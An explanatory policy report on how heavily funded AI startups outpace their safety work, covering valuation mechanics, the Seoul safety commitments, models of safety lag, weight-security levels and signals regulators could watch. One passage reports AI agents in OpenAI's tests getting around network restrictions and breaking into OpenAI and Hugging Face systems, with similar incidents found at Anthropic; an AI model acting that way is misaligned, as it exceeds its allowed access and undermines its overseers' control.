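# When AI companies grow faster than their safety work: large funding rounds, late safety commitments and what regulators can do

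## What a funding round and a safety commitment are

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) get most of their money from private investors, in separate deals called funding rounds. In one round, investors can value a company at billions of dollars before it has a product or more than a handful of staff. The money lets the company rent computing power and train capable models. But it also needs people to test those models for dangerous abilities, security to stop thieves from copying them, and someone with the authority to hold back a release. If these safeguards are not in place until after the models are built, the company can cause harm in the meantime that it is not equipped to prevent. Governments have to decide when their rules should start to apply, and what to ask of a company that has not yet put these safeguards in place.

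The vocabulary for this problem comes partly from venture capital and partly from promises that AI companies made at an international summit in 2024.

### How one round sets a valuation

Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, is a Paris company founded by Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. It works on "world models", AI systems that learn to predict what will happen in physical surroundings. On 10 March 2026 the company announced a $1.03 billion funding round in *Official launch* (2026). Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion "pre-money", meaning before their new money was added, according to CNA's *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion* (2026).

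Pre-money means before the new cash arrives. Adding the cash gives the post-money valuation:

$3.5 billion + $1.03 billion = $4.53 billion

The new investors' stake is their money divided by that total, $1.03 billion / $4.53 billion, or about 23%. Most press reports of the AMI round gave the $3.5 billion figure. Headlines often leave out whether a valuation includes the new money, which here makes a difference of $1.03 billion.

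Investors and founders agree on a price per share. Suppose, for illustration, that AMI had 350 million shares before the round. At a pre-investment valuation of $3.5 billion, each share costs $10, so $1.03 billion buys 103 million new shares. The company then has 453 million shares, worth $4.53 billion at $10 each. The count normally includes shares that have not been issued yet. Silicon Legal's *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) defines the "fully diluted" total as the number of shares there would be if every option and convertible security became common stock, including options that the company has set aside for future hires.

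Investors put $1.03 billion into AMI. The other $3.5 billion of its $4.53 billion valuation is the price of the new shares multiplied by the number of existing shares, which did not change hands. The valuation is not a measure of sales either. Fortune (2025) called AMI a "pre-revenue startup" three months before the round closed, and the chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned against expecting a quick product or quick income. AMI starts with fundamental research, LeBrun said in remarks published in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The company was not yet three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). It had about a dozen employees, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*, which works out at well over $300 million of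 valuation per employee. The press calls new, heavily funded companies that put research before products "neolabs".

Valuations of this kind can change very quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reported that a lab founded in late 2025 to train AI with less data and computing power had raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a $6 billion valuation, four times its January valuation. If the $6 billion includes the new money, a sixth of it is the cash raised. The rest reflects what the latest investors would pay for a share, which can rise even if the company's models become no more capable.

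### Why the headline figure runs high

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, while founders and employees hold common shares. Investors can convert preferred shares into common shares if the company does well. If it does badly, preferred shares protect them, usually by entitling them to get their money back before common shareholders get anything. The post-money formula values every share as if it carried the protections of the newest ones.

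*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) shows how much this can matter, using the case of Square, a payments company. In October 2014 Square sold 9.7 million preferred shares at $15.46 each. It had 388 million shares on a fully diluted basis, so the press reported a valuation of $6 billion, although the sale covered only 2.5% of the shares. The buyers were guaranteed at least $15.46 a share if the company was bought or liquidated, and at least $18.56 if it listed on the stock market. Both claims ranked ahead of every other shareholder's. Square listed a year later at $9 a share. The October investors received enough extra shares to bring the value of each share they had bought up to $18.56, while the common shareholders had no such guarantee.

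Gornall and Strebulaev measured the distortion by treating each class of share as a set of options on the company's eventual value. They found the company value at which the newest shares would be worth exactly what investors had just paid, then used it to price the other classes. For Square, that value was $2.2 billion, so the reported valuation was 171% too high.

Gornall and Strebulaev applied the method to 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. In the 2019 revision of their paper, they found that post-money valuations were on average 48% above fair value. Fourteen companies were valued at more than double their fair value, and 65 of the 135 were worth less than $1 billion at fair value. A company's post-money valuation can also rise while its fair value falls. In 2008 the rocket company SpaceX raised its post-money valuation by 36% by promising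 new investors twice their money back, while its fair value fell by 67% according to their model.

These are model estimates for companies that raised money before the present AI boom. The 48% should not be applied to AMI, because the average unicorn in the sample had eight classes of share, built up over years, while AMI had only just closed its seed round, normally a startup's first. Still, an outsider who has not seen a company's share terms cannot tell how far a headline figure overstates its value.

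Some startups now add to the difficulty by selling shares at two prices within days or weeks and announcing the higher one. Starcloud, which plans data centres in space, announced a valuation of $1.1 billion in March 2026, but Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* cites two people familiar with the deal who said the first part of the round valued the company at $250 million. *The Art of the Two-Step*, by the law firm Foley, cites data from the share-registry company Carta showing 20 such deals in the preceding six to twelve months. That is a small number, but Foley expects more.

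The cash raised is therefore a better guide than the valuation to what a company might build. AMI was valued at $4.53 billion, but the round gave it $1.03 billion to spend on computers and researchers.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

A safety commitment is a company's public promise to do something specific about the risks of its models, often by a set date. AMI's launch notice described the systems it is building as "controllable and safe", which describes a product but doesn't commit the company to any particular step.

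The Frontier AI Safety Commitments go much further. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of an intergovernmental AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations signed, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China.

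The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its core is a procedure that each company promises to follow:

1. Assess the risks of a model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduces it.
3. Explain how safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so that whoever copies them has the model).
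4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The signatories also promised to keep investing in their ability to do all this, to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to it, and to be open about how they do it. As proof, each was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. That summit was due to open on Monday 10 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), which gave the companies a little under nine months.

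The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them. Each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and may change its approach later if it publicly explains why. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. A new company that has raised a billion dollars but not yet trained such a model would have little to do under them even if it signed.

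Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of them had not published the framework they had promised. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which showed six companies without a published framework in late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other twelve had published their frameworks, though at least one company, xAI, missed the deadline.

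### From a promise to the capacity to keep it

A safety framework is a document in which a company states which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk makes it act, and what it then does. A good one works as a set of if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack, the company must put specified protections in place before release, and pause if it cannot.

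Most published frameworks are looser than that. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic's framework highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, but the field's immaturity cannot fully explain the low scores, because a company that adopted the best practices already found among its peers would have scored 54%. A common weakness was the use of wording such as "may consider" for the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. Outsiders cannot tell afterwards whether a company kept to a commitment worded this way.

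Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first from September 2023 and at least four from 2026. Frequent revision may mean that a company is learning, or that it is loosening its rules. Stelling and colleagues found cases in which commitments had become weaker without a clear justification.

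*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that it often remains unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. A company might do more than its document requires, or much less. This report therefore uses the term "safety capacity" for the people, tests, security, procedures and authority that a company has for finding and managing the risks of its models. A small group can write a framework, but carrying it out takes testers who know what a dangerous result looks like, computing time, and a manager who can delay a launch against the wishes of the sales team. The Seoul promise of "sufficient resources" was a promise of safety capacity, but it didn't include a number, so it is far harder to check than whether a document was published on time.

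The safety capacity a company needs depends on its exposure, which is the harm its models could do at a given time through use, theft or failure, inside or outside the company. Exposure can be high before any customer has used a model, because employees use it and thieves may want it. The safety lag is the time between when a company needs a given level of safety capacity and when it has it. The transition period runs from when exposure outgrows capacity until capacity catches up.

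A hypothetical example shows how the last two differ. A company raises $1 billion in January. On 1 April it finishes training a model that can break into poorly defended computer systems, and on 1 August it starts selling a stronger model.

| What the company needs | Need begins | In place | Safety lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 1 April | 1 July | 3 months |
| Protection of the weights against theft | 1 April | 1 October | 6 months |
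| Monitoring of customers for misuse | 1 August | 1 February | 6 months |

The transition period lasts ten months, from 1 April to 1 February, even though no single lag is longer than six months, because the second model created a new need before the company had met the old ones. A company that keeps training stronger models could stay in transition for years even if it closes each gap fairly quickly.

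None of these periods starts with the January funding round. The round makes the April model affordable, and a company that used the months between them to hire testers and secure its systems might have no lag. In March 2026, AMI was at that early stage, with a dozen people, a billion dollars and no product. Its exposure was probably still small despite its very high valuation.

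## Why money arrives faster than the capacity to manage risk

AMI could start spending its $1.03 billion as soon as the round closed. It could not build a working safety organisation as quickly, because some parts of safety capacity take months to develop and others take years. A young company can therefore fall behind on safety even if its managers want to keep up. It can also fall behind because they would rather spend the money on something else, and for the first year or two an outsider may not be able to tell which reason applies.

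### How long each thing takes to get

Cash arrives first, because investors pay when a round closes. AMI reached that point within months of its founding.

A company gets computing power once it has signed a contract and the provider has machines free. Nobody seems to publish a typical wait for new customers, but suppliers fill the largest orders over years. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those commitments extend years into the future. A startup with one billion dollars needs far less computing power, but it also has less bargaining power with suppliers.

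Hiring takes longer than raising money. There is no general figure for how fast new AI companies hire researchers or safety staff, but at Anthropic, an established company, the security team grew from two part-time people to a few dozen in about two years, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long a company needs to build a programme of tests for dangerous abilities from scratch. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) does report that outside evaluators who get a model three weeks or less before its release usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run tests that failed. They also lack time to build scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Without it, a test can make a model look less capable than it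 is. These evaluators are specialists, so a company that starts with no tests or testers presumably needs months.

The company's own safety team then has to interpret the test results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for developers to disclose how much time their safety teams had for this work before release. For some past releases, they had only hours or days.

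The best published estimates of how long safeguards take to build are for security against well-resourced thieves. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed security specialists from government, industry and AI companies about protecting model weights. Its report lists urgent measures, most of which a company could achieve "within about a year" if it made them a priority. These measures include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and guarding against theft by employees. Defences against the most capable states could take much longer, and RAND gives five years as an example.

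RAND sorts defences into five security levels according to the attackers they should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic incident response |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Qualified staff available at all times; procedures and money for rapid response |
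| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff with experience of advanced hacking groups; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Staff who can find unknown software flaws; four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

A startup meets part of RAND's first security level by using a modern cloud provider. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could reach level 5, because some of the technology did not exist. It generally advises companies to finish one level before investing in the next. But a fast-growing company that must climb several levels in a few years may have to start the slowest measures alongside the basic ones.

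Two years later, the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security staff from AI companies, data centres and government, was still preparing for level 5, which it aims to make available to AI companies by 2028 or 2029. That roughly agrees with RAND's five years, but it is not an independent check because the task force built on RAND's work. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers the secure buildings, specialised hardware and organisational skills that companies must plan years ahead. Once those are ready, a company should be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to, but an unprepared company cannot switch in that time however much it spends.

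In a 2025 proposal, IFP, an American think tank, pointed out that attackers can quickly turn a new AI tool against existing weaknesses, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate with others before using it on critical systems.

A research company like AMI may also have something worth stealing before it has trained a large model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. These are spread across code, documents and people's memories, so a company cannot lock them away as it can a file of model weights. An employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

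Incident response means noticing that something has gone wrong, understanding it and containing it. There is no good estimate of how long a new company takes to learn this, but even large companies can be slow to respond. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three similar incidents, and later a fourth. OpenAI took about two months to see what was happening even with engineers to watch its network, and a company of a dozen people might not have anyone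 to do that.

A board with the power to stop a release is the quickest item to create on paper. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a laboratory could publish the names of the people who hold such powers within a week. But they consider a power to stop a release real only if someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. The person who holds it also needs information, independence and enough time to decide. Much of the information comes from the evaluation programme, so the board cannot make an informed decision until the tests work. Independence is also a problem because a young startup's board usually consists of founders and early investors, who stand to gain from a launch. It is not known how long a new board takes to overcome these problems.

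### Why more money does not remove the wait

The slow items depend heavily on people who know the company and have worked together. Edith Penrose, an American-born economist, made such people the centre of a theory of company growth. She spent the summer of 1954 inside the Hercules Powder Company, a chemicals maker, as Langlois (2024), in *Edith Penrose*, recounts, and published *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* five years later. At the time most economists took little interest in what happened inside a firm. Penrose wanted to know what limits the speed at which a firm can grow, and found the limit in its managers. Mahoney (2009), in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959)*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

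1. A firm can carry out only as much expansion as its experienced managers can plan and oversee.
2. It cannot hire such managers from outside, because part of their value comes from having worked in this firm and with each other.
3. New recruits gain that experience by working with the existing managers, who have limited time to teach them.
4. If the firm expands faster than its recruits can learn, it becomes less efficient.

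If each experienced manager can train one newcomer a year, a team of four becomes eight after one year and sixteen after two, whether the firm has ten million dollars or a billion. A firm with enough money can hire faster than that, but the recruits then have to learn from people who are already busy.

Economists call this the Penrose effect. Its main testable prediction is that a firm that grows very fast in one period should grow more slowly in the next, because its managers had no time to train others. Tan and Mahoney (2007), in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*, describe the earlier evidence as "supportive, but not robust". One of the supportive studies, *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, looked at Japanese companies that had entered American industries and found that fast growth reduced later growth in industries with high levels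 of unionisation, globalisation and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot easily write down. Testing AI models for dangerous abilities probably involves a lot of tacit knowledge, because the methods are new and still changing. But these studies measured growth, not safety. Fast-growing banks are a closer comparison, because a bank that outgrows its risk controls can lose other people's money.

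The same research suggests ways to relax the limit. Tan and Mahoney found that Japanese companies were better able to keep growing in America if they had sent more experienced staff from home at the start. An AI company might get a similar benefit by hiring several people who already worked together on safety at an older laboratory. Tan and Mahoney also cite two studies in which American firms that franchised grew faster than firms that opened their own outlets, because franchising took less of their managers' time. Hiring outside testers and using a cloud provider's security products could also save an AI company's managers time, but the company would still need its own people to decide whether a test result should stop a release.

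*Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) extends Penrose's idea of a limit from managers to anything a company has to build up and cannot buy, such as a reputation or research skill. The paper compares these assets to water in a bathtub. A company can open the tap at once by raising its spending, but the water level takes time to rise, and some water leaks out as knowledge becomes obsolete.

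Dierickx and Cool call the extra cost of hurrying "time compression diseconomies". A company gains more know-how by spending at a steady rate for a whole period than by spending at twice the rate for half the period, even though the total bill is the same. To get the same result in half the time, it must more than double its rate of spending, which raises the total bill. Their example is business students, who may not learn as much in a one-year course as in a two-year course even if the school doubles every input except time.

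Other features of their theory fit safety work. Building from a low base can be harder than adding to a large one, which puts a company with no safety team at a disadvantage. Progress on one asset may also depend on another. RAND found that a company has to bring its copies of the weights together before it can apply many other controls. Safety capacity can also erode, like water leaking from the bathtub, because a test that was hard enough for last year's model may reveal little about this year's.

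Dierickx and Cool warned that many assets do not behave this way, and there is good evidence that hurrying can save money. In *Time Compression (Dis)economies*, Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018) studied 459 oil and gas investment projects from 1997 to 2010. Only 12% would have become more expensive if the firm had gone faster. On average, finishing one month sooner would have cut costs by $6.3 million, so many of these firms were moving more slowly than their own costs justified. Larger firms and those with more management experience were better at speeding up, and a new AI company has neither advantage. Building an oil platform is also more familiar work than building a test for an ability that no model had a year ago. Even so, the study gives reason to doubt a company that says its safety work cannot go any faster.

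### A simple model of the lag

*Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018) used a computer simulation of stocks and flows to show how limits on absorbing new resources make hurrying costly. A much simpler model can illustrate how the speed of growth affects the gap between safety capacity and exposure, though its numbers do not describe any real company.

Let E be a company's exposure and C its safety capacity, in units chosen so that C = E means the capacity is just sufficient. The company adds capacity in proportion to the gap:

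dC/dt = (E − C)/τ

Tau (τ) is the time the company would need to close the gap at its present pace if the gap stopped growing. If τ is one year and the gap is 12 units, the company is adding one unit of capacity a month.

Now let exposure grow continuously at rate g. The ratio C/E rises as the company builds capacity and falls as exposure grows. Writing r for the ratio, it changes at the rate (1 − r)/τ − gr. The two effects balance when

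C/E = 1/(1 + gτ)

If exposure doubles every year, g is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. With τ at one year, the company keeps building capacity but never catches up, because capacity settles at 1/1.69, or 59%, of what it needs. If exposure grows tenfold every year, g is about 2.30 and the company also keeps building, but capacity settles at 30% of what it needs.

| Time to close a gap (τ) | Exposure doubles yearly | Exposure grows tenfold yearly |
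|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 74% | 46% |
| 1 year | 59% | 30% |
| 2 years | 42% | 18% |

Halving τ helps, but a company whose exposure grows tenfold a year would have to cut τ to about three and a half months to match the slower-growing company's 59%.

The safety lag in months is how long ago exposure was small enough for today's capacity to manage. In the model, it equals ln(1 + gτ)/g. With τ at one year, the lag is about nine months if exposure doubles yearly and six months if it grows tenfold. The faster grower has the shorter lag but the larger shortfall, because its exposure grows more in six months than the other's does in nine. A regulator who compared only the lags would therefore focus on the company with the smaller shortfall.

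Exposure can also jump once and then stay level, for example when a company finishes a far more capable model and trains no others for a while. If capacity matched exposure before a tenfold jump, it is now 10% of what the company needs, which leaves a gap of 90%. The gap shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/τ), so it takes τ × ln 9, or about 2.2τ, to fall to 10%. If τ is one year, the company needs more than two years to reach 90% of the capacity it needs.

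Among other simplifications, the model treats safety capacity as one quantity, whereas RAND warns that spending on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another. A company at "59%" might have every safeguard half-built, or most of them finished and its model weights unprotected. Some safeguards, such as a secure building, are also of little use until they are complete.

In the equation, the company also adds capacity fastest when the gap is widest. But Penrose's theory implies that capacity grows slowly at first, because a small team can train only a few newcomers. If capacity can at most double each year, going from 10% to 90% takes about 3.2 years instead of 2.2.

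In other respects the model is too pessimistic. It assumes that a company reacts only after a gap opens, but a company can prevent the gap by hiring testers before it trains the AI system they will test, or by delaying the system.

Finally, the model assumes that the company wants to close the whole gap.

### When companies choose not to spend

Perhaps companies could build safety capacity much faster but choose not to, because investors reward growth and rivals will not wait. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry must improve its most capable models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right. But according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. They add that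 investors will not let companies slow down either, having put so much money into fast progress. On this account, a chief executive who sincerely wants more time for safety may still decide not to take it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that companies are choosing to build models faster than anyone can check them. They distinguish this from researchers' incomplete understanding of the models they build, which is a limit of science.

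The lead times offer some support for this view. Most of the urgent measures on RAND's list would take about a year, yet in 2024 the leading AI companies had not fully carried them out, though several were established and well funded. RAND also doubted that companies would build the more advanced defences without outside pressure. Testing time often depends on the release schedule. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that short tests help developers meet their release dates, while longer ones may delay them. A company that gives its safety team two days to study the results could usually give it two weeks by launching later.

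Rosenbacke and colleagues do not measure how strongly investors reward speed, and an executive who blames rivals for the pace benefits from being believed. Companies' choices also don't fully explain why risk management lags behind funding, since in 2024 no company could have bought level 5 security at any price.

A small change to the model shows why the two explanations are hard to tell apart. If a company aims for only a fraction k of the capacity it needs, the ratio settles at k/(1 + gτ). With τ at one year, the ratio settles at 30% both for a company that aims for half and whose exposure doubles yearly, and for one that aims for full capacity but whose exposure grows tenfold yearly. An inspector would find the same shortfall at both. If exposure then stopped growing, the first company's ratio would rise only to 50%, while the second's would approach 100%.

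The explanations therefore make different predictions about what happens next:

| Situation | If companies are unable | If companies are unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| A company gets older and richer | The gap narrows | The gap remains |
| Exposure stops growing | Capacity catches up | Capacity stops at the company's own target |
| A safeguard is quick and cheap | The company has it early | The company may still lack it |
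| A new rule binds all rivals at once | Little changes at first | Safeguards that companies had put off appear quickly |

Safety scores for companies of different ages can test the first prediction, as long as the comparison accounts for how much risk each company has to manage. An older company may have built far more safety capacity than a startup and still have a wider gap between its risk and its capacity, because its models are more dangerous.

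A company that chooses to put off security work may also lose the ability to do it later. Chip makers need years to develop new security features, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that an AI company has to approach them while they are still designing the chip. A company that decides in its first year not to bother may want the protection in its third and be unable to get it. It could then truthfully tell a regulator that it needed more time, but the regulator would also have to ask when the company could first have started.

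## Spotting a fast-growing developer before it releases a model

Before a regulator can ask when a company should have started its safety work, it must know that the company exists and when its models became a risk. This is difficult with neolabs because most have nothing on sale. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count by The Economist of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

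Other counts give very different totals. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, by the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, counts more than 40 neolabs that raised $40 billion over three years. Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns* lists only twelve labs, all without a product, but puts their fundraising at more than $29 billion, which is more than The Economist found for 29 labs. The totals depend on which companies the author includes and when the count ends, so a government that wanted a reliable list would have to make its own.

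### Safe Superintelligence's first two years

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has reached a very high valuation while outsiders know almost nothing about its models. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. By September it had ten employees and had raised $1 billion. Sources put its valuation at $5 billion, according to a Reuters story in BusinessLIVE, and Gross said the company would spend "a couple of years" on research before releasing a product. By April 2025 SSI had raised another $2 billion at a reported valuation of $32 billion, more than six times the September figure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*.

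On 27 July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would give the company access to its next generation of AI chips. Neither company disclosed the amount. The usual figure of $5 billion comes from an unnamed source cited in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026). The total SSI had raised before then is also uncertain. A Wall Street Journal article in Mint put it at $3 billion in January 2026, while *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia*, published by CTech, put it at about $7 billion. The lower figure is more likely, because it matches the two known rounds and, with Nvidia's reported $5 billion added, The Economist's later total of $8 billion. At the time of the Nvidia deal, SSI had a few dozen employees and had not published any research.

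SSI says on its website that it plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*). This statement of intent is much less than a safety framework.

The sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments promised in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. SSI was not among them because it was founded a month later. Two other well-funded neolabs, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, were not original signatories either. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation and offers a service for customising AI models. Reflection AI raised $2 billion at an $8 billion valuation in October 2025 to build an open-source model.

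### The signals, from funding to release

Six kinds of event could alert a regulator to a company like SSI. The warning times in the table are rough estimates of how long each event occurs before the company has a capable model.

| Event | Who sees it first | Likely warning | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding round | Investors, then the press and sometimes a securities regulator | Months to years | A company that never trains a large model |
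| Chip or cloud contract | The supplier | Weeks to a year or more | Computing power for customers or small experiments |
| Power connection or building permit | The utility and the local planning office | A year or more | A data centre for other tenants |
| Start of a large training run | The company, possibly its cloud provider | Weeks to months | A large model with narrow abilities |
| Internal use | Employees | None | Routine use of a weak model |
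| Public release | Everyone | None | A harmless product |

Many American companies that raise money by selling shares privately rely on Regulation D, a legal exemption from the registration that a public offering needs. They must file a short notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within 15 days after the first investor is irrevocably committed to invest (SEC, *Filing a Form D Notice*, 2024). Anyone can read the filings online, and a company cannot ask the SEC to keep the required information confidential, according to staff guidance reprinted in Dunshee's *Form D* (2026).

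On the form, the company has to name its directors and officers and give its industry, the type of securities and the amount raised. Disclosing revenue is optional. The form has no field for valuation, computing power or safety work, so a regulator would learn that a company had money but not what it planned to build.

Many companies raise money without filing a Form D. Hanley and Yu, in *Strategic Regulatory Non-Disclosure*, compared about 44,000 venture capital rounds from 2009 to 2019 with the SEC's records and found no filing for about 58% of them. Some of these companies may have used another exemption, but in California most companies raising capital had filed neither a Form D nor the state's own notice. Companies were more likely to file if the round was large or the press had already covered them, and less likely if they were young or in a high-tech industry. A billion-dollar AI startup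 fits both descriptions, so the study is little help in predicting whether it would file.

A company that files late keeps its exemption. In December 2024 the SEC did penalize two companies and an investment adviser for not filing the form, which Morrison Foerster's *Three Firms That Engaged in General Solicitation Settle with SEC* called somewhat surprising because the SEC had not made such cases a priority. All three had solicited investors publicly. A lab that privately approaches a few wealthy funds may be able to use an exemption that does not require the form.

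A regulator can find the largest rounds by reading the news. Reuters reported SSI's first billion dollars almost two years before the Nvidia deal. False alarms would be few enough to check by hand. WilmerHale (2026), a law firm, counted 25 venture rounds of at least $1 billion across all industries in 2025, or about one every two weeks. It counted 152 of at least $250 million, or about three a week. But even a $250 million threshold would have missed Flapping Airplanes in January 2026, when it raised $180 million with 11 employees. It raised its $1 billion nine months later.

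**Chips and cloud services.** A computing contract is better evidence that a company is about to train a large model, but often only the supplier and the customer know about it. The public learned of SSI's contracts because the suppliers announced them. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*, Alphabet's cloud business announced in April 2025 that it would sell SSI access to its AI chips, the same week a source revealed Alphabet's investment in the company. The Nvidia deal should increase SSI's computing power tenfold within 12 months. Neither company gave the starting level, so outsiders cannot work out how large a model SSI could train.

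Nvidia obtained "rare access" to the research of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) before investing in it. A chip supplier may therefore be a better source of information about a secretive lab than anything the lab has published.

If a regulator knew the number of chips, it could estimate the earliest date on which a company could finish a large model. Suppose that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and that training uses 40% of this. A company with 10,000 chips performs 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second. To reach the 10^26 operations at which American state laws define a frontier model, it would need

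10^26 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

A developer with 100,000 chips would need 29 days to reach 10^26 operations and about three days to pass the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25. These are minimum times, since a research lab may use most of its chips for small experiments.

If a company builds its own data centre, building and power permits can reveal it long before the chips arrive. Permits would have revealed little about SSI, which relied mainly on Google's chips, because a permit for a Google data centre does not name the startups that will rent machines inside it.

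A company knows roughly how many operations a large training run will take because it has to reserve the machines in advance. Its cloud provider may notice thousands of chips working together for weeks without knowing what the customer is training.

A regulator that relied on the number of operations would get some false alarms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model that is above the computing threshold for general-purpose models but can only transcribe speech. The regulator could also miss dangerous models trained with fewer operations, which neolabs may be especially likely to build. Flapping Airplanes is trying to train AI with less data, and Sutskever has said that the "age of scaling" is ending. If Flapping Airplanes or Sutskever's lab succeeds, its first powerful model might need far fewer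 operations than a similar model from an older company.

Employees can start using a model before training has finished, and outsiders will not know unless someone tells them. A public release is easy to see but comes too late to serve as a warning. SSI plans to go straight to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks, so its first release could be an extremely capable system. Reflection AI plans to publish its models' weights, and it cannot take them back from people who have downloaded them.

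### Can a company with no product endanger anyone?

There is no risk of customers misusing a company's models before it has any customers. Safety rules could also take up much of a dozen-person lab's time, and many of these labs will never build anything dangerous. Ashu Garg, an investor at Foundation Capital, told the Journal that the vast majority of neolabs would end up with something only incrementally better than the alternatives. The EU's AI Act partly reflects this reasoning, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

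The objection is sound for a lab that has money but no trained model, such as AMI in March 2026. A thief might steal valuable research secrets from such a lab, but it has no model that could carry out an attack.

A capable model can cause harm before its developer releases it. A thief can copy the weights, or the developer can lose control of the model during its own tests. According to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

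The incident is a reason to look at what a lab's models can do, whether or not the lab has customers. It doesn't justify treating every research lab as dangerous, because OpenAI had some of the most capable models in the world and a neolab's early models may be much weaker.

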